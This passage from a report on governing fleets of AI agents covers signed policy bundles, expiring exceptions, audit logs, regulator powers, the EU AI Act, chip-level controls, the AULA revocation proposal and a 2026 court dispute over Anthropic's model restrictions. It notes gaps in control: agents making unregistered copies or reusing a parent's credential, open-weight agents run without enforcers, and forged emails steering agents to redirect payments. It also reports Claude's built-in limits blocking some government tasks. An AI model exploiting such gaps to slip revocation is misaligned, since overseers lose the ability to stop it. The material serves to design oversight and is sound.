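| New permission | The owner of the data or tool, and security | One year |
| Exception to a prohibition | Whoever set the prohibition, and the owner of the data or tool | Days |
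| Change to this list | Two directors with offline keys | Until they replace it |

The last row needs the most protection, because anyone who can change the list can give themselves all the other powers. The company should also record which person held each role's key and when. Otherwise a signature will show only that "the head of payroll" approved a rule, not who had that job at the time.

Departments can safely add prohibitions under deny-overrides, since no addition cancels a company-wide ban, but each department's reach needs a limit. Payroll should be able to restrict its own agents however it likes. It should also be able to restrict any other agent that touches salary data, because it is responsible for that data, but not to stop the sales team's agents from sending brochures. An enforcer can check these limits if the trust root lists the agents and data labels that each department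 may name in its rules. Similarly, managers of Synapse, a biomedical data platform that Kassem and colleagues describe, can attach conditions at several levels, and everything below that level inherits them.

### Exceptions that end by themselves

Suppose the payroll ban is in force when a bank closes, and 40 employees need new account details by Friday. The company could withdraw the ban on Wednesday and restore it on Friday evening. But an enforcer that lost its connection on Thursday would not receive the restored ban and would still allow payroll writes the following week.

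Keeping the ban and adding an exception with a time limit is safer. The rule would deny payroll writes unless agent number 1,412 is changing bank details before 18:00 on Friday. An enforcer with an accurate clock can then end the exception on time, even if it is disconnected from the centre. A limit of 40 changes would narrow the exception further, as long as the database keeps the count.

Exceptions also accumulate. If each of 20 departments grants two a month and none expires, the company has 480 after a year. If each expires after 30 days, it has about 40 at any time, few enough to review. Each renewal should require a new signature and a stated reason. If staff keep renewing the same exception, the rule is probably wrong and its owner should change it.

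Informal approvals are harder to control. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a product that lets a team member approve an agent's request for extra permissions through Slack, a workplace chat service. They accept this for low-risk work inside one company. For anything riskier, they object that the message does not show whether the approver had the authority to approve the request. The message is also stored separately from the rule it changed, so staff may edit or delete it while the permission stays in force. A company can keep the convenience of chat by treating the message as a request, which an authorised person then turns into a signed exception with an end date.

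### What a log must hold

An auditor who finds a forbidden payroll change needs to know whether the enforcer disobeyed its rules or obeyed old ones. For the payroll write that a disconnected enforcer allowed just after Tuesday's ban, the log entry should contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent, and the person it acts for | Agent 871, for a named finance manager |
| Proposed action | Change one employee's bank details |
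| Content hash of each bundle in use | The hash of version 41 |
| Version of the data labels | Monday's |
| Rule that decided, and any exception | Finance agents may write to finance databases; no exception |
| Latest signed proof that the rules were current | Monday, 17:00 |
| Decision and time | Allowed, Tuesday, 10:05 |
| Result | One row changed |

The auditor can conclude from this that the enforcer correctly applied rules that the company had replaced five minutes earlier. The company can fix this by making cached rules expire sooner. If the entry had shown the hash of version 42, the enforcer would be at fault. The company also has to keep every old bundle and set of labels for as long as it keeps the log, because the rules can't be recovered from a hash.

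If each log entry takes 500 bytes, the fleet's 346 million daily calls would produce about 173 gigabytes of logs a day. To store less, the company could keep full entries for refusals, changes and any use of sensitive data, and only hourly counts for routine lookups.

Blycha and colleagues link each record in their design to the one before it, so anyone who holds an earlier signed checkpoint can detect a later alteration. The company could therefore send its outside auditor a checkpoint every hour. A missing entry is harder to detect, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that outside tests cannot show whether a registry publishes every record it holds. For payroll, the database's own history can reveal changes that no enforcer recorded.

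### Three ways to involve a regulator

Suppose a regulator supervises 500 companies, each with 2,000 agents, and learns at 10:00 that forged emails are causing agents to redirect supplier payments. It could have one of three powers. The law might require every company to be able to stop and update its agents, but let the company sign those orders itself. The regulator might publish signed prohibitions that companies must load. Or the regulator might hold a key and sign orders that every enforcer follows directly.

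| | The company signs | The regulator publishes prohibitions | The regulator holds a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days, depending on the company | Minutes, plus any staged release | As fast as enforcers receive the order |
| Liability for a harmful order | Mainly the company | Shared, and likely to cause disputes | Mainly the regulator, if the law allows claims against it |
| Technical knowledge | The company knows its own systems | The regulator writes the rule and the company fits it to its systems | The regulator needs to know every company's systems |
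| Conflicts between countries | The company works out one set of rules | Prohibitions add up and may block lawful work | Two regulators may send opposite orders |
| Abuse or theft of a key | Harms one company | Can block work across the industry | Can stop every fleet, or redirect it if the key can grant permissions |

If companies sign their own rules, most of the harm will come from those that are slowest to update them. Even if 450 of the 500 companies ban the risky payments within an hour, the other 50 still have 100,000 agents working under the old rules. A legal deadline would help, and so would regular drills in which each company has to block a harmless test action and prove that it did.

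Published prohibitions reduce this delay, but a regulator cannot know what each company calls its database of suppliers. A rule such as "no agent may change a supplier's bank details without a person's approval" works only where somebody has labelled those details. The regulator would have to publish a standard set of labels in advance, along with test calls that each company's enforcers must block. A regulator's mistakes would also affect many companies. In the earlier example, a faulty ban on nine-digit numbers blocked 2,400 invoices a minute at one company. The same ban at 500 similar companies would block 1.2 million a minute. Companies should therefore be allowed to try even a mandatory rule on a few agents first, for a short period set by law.

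A regulator with its own key could act when a company refuses to or cannot be reached. But this power works best against companies that would have cooperated anyway, because a company determined to resist could remove its enforcers. A thief with the key could also stop a million agents at law-abiding companies. If a country adopts this design, the key should only be able to pause agents, for a day at most. Each order should require signatures from two separate public bodies and appear in a public log.

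Conflicting national laws are hard to handle under any arrangement. One country may order a company to keep its payment records for years, while another orders it to delete a resident's data. If both countries send their orders as prohibitions, one on deleting the records and the other on holding them, the enforcer can block deletion but cannot make an agent delete anything. If the company signs its own rules, it can at least apply each law only to the customers that law covers. It would have no chance to do so if a foreign regulator signed rules with its own key.

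For most uses, requiring companies to act within a deadline seems the best choice. Published prohibitions make sense for a short list of dangerous actions that every company can label the same way.

### A precedent from stock markets

US securities law already requires local checks that the regulated firm controls. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to a stock exchange must run automatic checks that block orders before they go out if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. The broker sets the limits and, with narrow exceptions, must keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control. Its chief executive must certify the checks every year.

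The rule did not stop a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, from sending millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm lost more than $460 million. In 2013, the SEC found that Knight's checks were inadequate and fined it $12 million. A regulator of agents should therefore test whether the checks work, instead of accepting a certificate that they exist.

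An order to buy shares is also easier to check than most agent actions, because a program can compare its price, quantity and account with set limits. A payment agent's purchases are very similar to share orders, but its emails are not.

### What EU law and US standards ask for

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places duties on both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that only corrects bank details would probably fall outside the category. For systems inside it:

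- Article 14 requires a design that lets a person interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.
- Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new users, while a recall takes it back from existing users or puts it out of service.
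- Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious enough risk, and to tell the provider and the authorities.
- Articles 12, 19 and 26 require the system to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 79 lets a national authority order correction, withdrawal or recall within a period it sets, of no more than 15 working days.

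As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028. A company should check the amended timetable before relying on either set of dates.

These articles correspond to the design in which the company signs. They do not require signed policy bundles, a local enforcer or a maximum revocation latency, and a log can satisfy them without identifying the policy version behind each decision. The architecture could add all of these. The difference in speed could be large, since an agent making two calls a second makes about 3.6 million in 15 working days. However, stopping a system quickly does not satisfy the rest of the Act, so a provider that disables a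 biased recruitment system in ten seconds must still find out why it was biased.

US work on agents' identities consists mainly of voluntary standards. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper created no legal duties. Voluntary standards could still help a regulator later, because a rule about "registered agents" is difficult to enforce if every vendor identifies its agents differently.

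### Putting the rules in hardware

Some researchers want to build checks into AI chips that the machine's owner could not easily remove. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work against signed rules that authorised parties could update. A simpler proposal is an offline licence, which would allow a chip to run for a set time or amount of computing. Without a new signed licence, the chip would then slow down or stop. This is an operation budget for a chip, and it shares the weakness that if the issuer fails, all the chips that depend on it fail too.

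Chips are poorly suited to enforcing a payroll rule, because they multiply large tables of numbers, and the calculations behind a bank transfer look much like those behind a poem. Chip-level rules are better suited to limiting how much computing someone uses or where the chips are. Who may sign the updates also matters more, because a bad rule could stop hospitals and power companies as well as the laboratory it was aimed at.

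Hardware beside the main computer can make finer distinctions. Blycha and colleagues describe NVIDIA Sentry, a reference design that monitors agents from a separate processor. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. Blycha and colleagues also propose "silicon enforcement" for robots and drones. A device would carry its most important rules on dedicated hardware, and a revocation would physically stop it. If the device lost contact, its authority would end at limits fixed in advance. The idea is at an early stage, and the paper cites a provisional patent application for the mechanism.

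### AULA and the legal side of revocation

All these designs stop an agent from acting, but they do not settle who pays for what it did just before it stopped. Suppose the example company revokes a purchasing agent's authority at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent orders $8,000 of equipment from a supplier that has not heard about the revocation. In common law countries such as England and Australia, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English court allowed a trader to claim payment for goods because nobody had told him that the buyer's authority had ended. The law does not treat an AI agent as a legal agent, but Blycha and colleagues expect the company to face the same exposure.

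Their proposal from November, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), joins the technical revocation to a legal one. It has a policy authority, which the paper calls a control plane, and an enforcer beside each party's systems, which it calls a legal interlock. It would work like this:

1. The company enters the agent in an independent registry, which links it to an identified person or company that the law can hold responsible.
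2. The company and its supplier sign a contract in two matching forms, ordinary legal text and clauses that a program can apply.
3. An event listed in the contract triggers the revocation. It might be a breach, the end of the contract, an order from an authority, or the agent making an unregistered copy of itself.
4. The control plane sends the revocation to the agent's enforcer, which acknowledges it and refuses further actions. Every credential derived from the agent's own also becomes invalid, so its helpers lose their authority without separate orders.
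5. The revocation then travels to the enforcers of suppliers and other outside parties, and the registry records it.

The contract can provide that the supplier has notice of a revocation once the registry records it, and can specify who bears any loss before then. The system records when the authority ended in law and when the agent stopped, so both sides can measure the gap. A supplier that has received no notice of the revocation can rely on the agent's credential only until it expires. With ten-minute credentials, the disputed period for the $8,000 order could not last beyond 10:10.

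This is a useful addition to the technical designs, which do little for a supplier that shipped goods in good faith. However, while notice through the registry binds the parties to the contract, Blycha and colleagues say its effect on anyone else depends on new legislation. The contract may also give the other side time to fix a breach, which delays revocation until that time has passed. This delay is fair in a dispute over late delivery but dangerous when an attacker controls the agent, so the contract needs a separate power to suspend the agent immediately. AULA's milder step of narrowing an agent's permissions might serve this purpose.

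The registry would be powerful too. Its operator could revoke a company's agents and then refuse to register new ones. If banks and suppliers accepted only registered agents, that company could no longer automate its business. A registry therefore needs an appeals process and some independence from the government of the day. AULA remains a proposal, and the paper's list of remaining work includes a formal threat model, detailed technical standards and tests of whether the system works.

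### Agents and rules that the design does not reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without an enforcer. Blycha and colleagues concede that nothing in AULA prevents this. The remaining option is to control what such an agent can obtain from others. A bank can refuse to open an account for an agent without a registered owner, and a cloud company can refuse to rent it computers. These refusals would hamper an agent that needs money or an employer, but would do little to stop one that writes fraudulent emails from its owner's laptop.

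Unregistered copies create a similar problem inside a company. Credential checks will reject a copy that has no credential, and AULA makes the company liable for the copy if the contract says so. But a copy that takes its parent's credential will pass those checks until the credential expires or the revocation arrives, unless the key is stored in hardware that prevents copying.

A regulator may have no authority over an operator registered abroad. A French authority cannot make a company in another country load its prohibitions, but it can require French banks to check the agents they deal with. AULA would let a bank verify a foreign registration if the bank's government had published a list of registries it trusts. Governments would then have to agree on which registries to trust, because an operator could otherwise register in the country with the weakest rules, as shipowners sometimes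 do.

The most common difficulty is probably rules that a program cannot check. "Treat applicants fairly", for example, has no label or threshold to compare with a tool call. About one in six of the coding-project rules described earlier had the same problem. AULA allows judgements of meaning alongside its fixed clauses, but these judgements can be wrong, and a fixed clause can omit something that turns out to matter. The enforcer can instead refer doubtful cases to a person. If only one call in 10,000 needed this, the example fleet would still send its staff about 34,600 cases a day. Blycha and colleagues would limit the referrals from a whole group of agents and restrict what the group may do until people catch up. They would also forbid an agent from approving a request from a copy it had made.

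A company can avoid some of this by replacing a vague rule with a narrower one that a program can check, such as "no agent may reject an applicant without a person's approval". This rule makes somebody responsible for each rejection, although the decisions may still be unfair.

### When the customer fears the control channel

A vague rule also creates a dispute about who decides what it means, which became a legal question in 2026. The US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In March, the Department declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

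In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

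Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would become a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Department considered unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that reading will make technology companies' ordinary licence terms look like hostile acts.

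A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) had ruled for Anthropic under the other law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The order also examined how much control Anthropic had over Claude. A Department memorandum had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and it backed away from its claim that there was a backdoor. Updating Claude meant replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Department and cloud providers could test first. The two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce on the Department's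 systems.

According to the district court, one set of refusals occurred because the CDC, the US public health agency, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The two courts focused partly on different kinds of influence. A supplier can limit a customer through a contract, through training before delivery, or through a live channel that changes the rules afterwards. The evidence in California showed that Anthropic had no live channel into the Department's systems. The appeals court relied instead on limits in the model and the contract, and on the uncertainty they caused. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Katsas was concerned that the model was "still unpredictable". The government had conceded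 in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The appeals case was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

If trained-in limits can count as a supply chain risk, a supplier's signing key would worry such a customer much more. Whoever held the key could change the customer's rules overnight, whether in a contract dispute, by mistake, after a theft or on the orders of a foreign government. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of something essential. An official complained that Anthropic had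 wanted the Department to call it in real time for permission to go beyond either of the two limits. Such an exception process makes the supplier part of the customer's chain of command, even if it never refuses a request.

Suppliers have reasons to want some control. Anthropic told the Department that its limits came from knowledge of how its models fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A supplier may also be first to learn of a dangerous fault, and a customer that cuts every connection will get the correction late. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that it was for the President and the Secretary of War to balance the competing risks. A private customer has no such authority over its supplier and has to settle the matter in the contract.

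A customer can keep control of its fleet by reserving the final signature on policy for itself. The supplier would publish signed prohibitions and explain each one, and the customer's own policy authority would test them and decide whether to load them. The contract would list the few prohibitions that the customer must accept, how long the supplier has to answer a request for an exception, and what happens if it does not answer. The supplier could end the contract if the customer broke these terms, but could not switch off the fleet. This would remove the danger of someone else holding a live channel to the fleet, but any limits that the supplier trained into the model would remain. The customer can discover those only by testing the model on its own tasks before relying on it.
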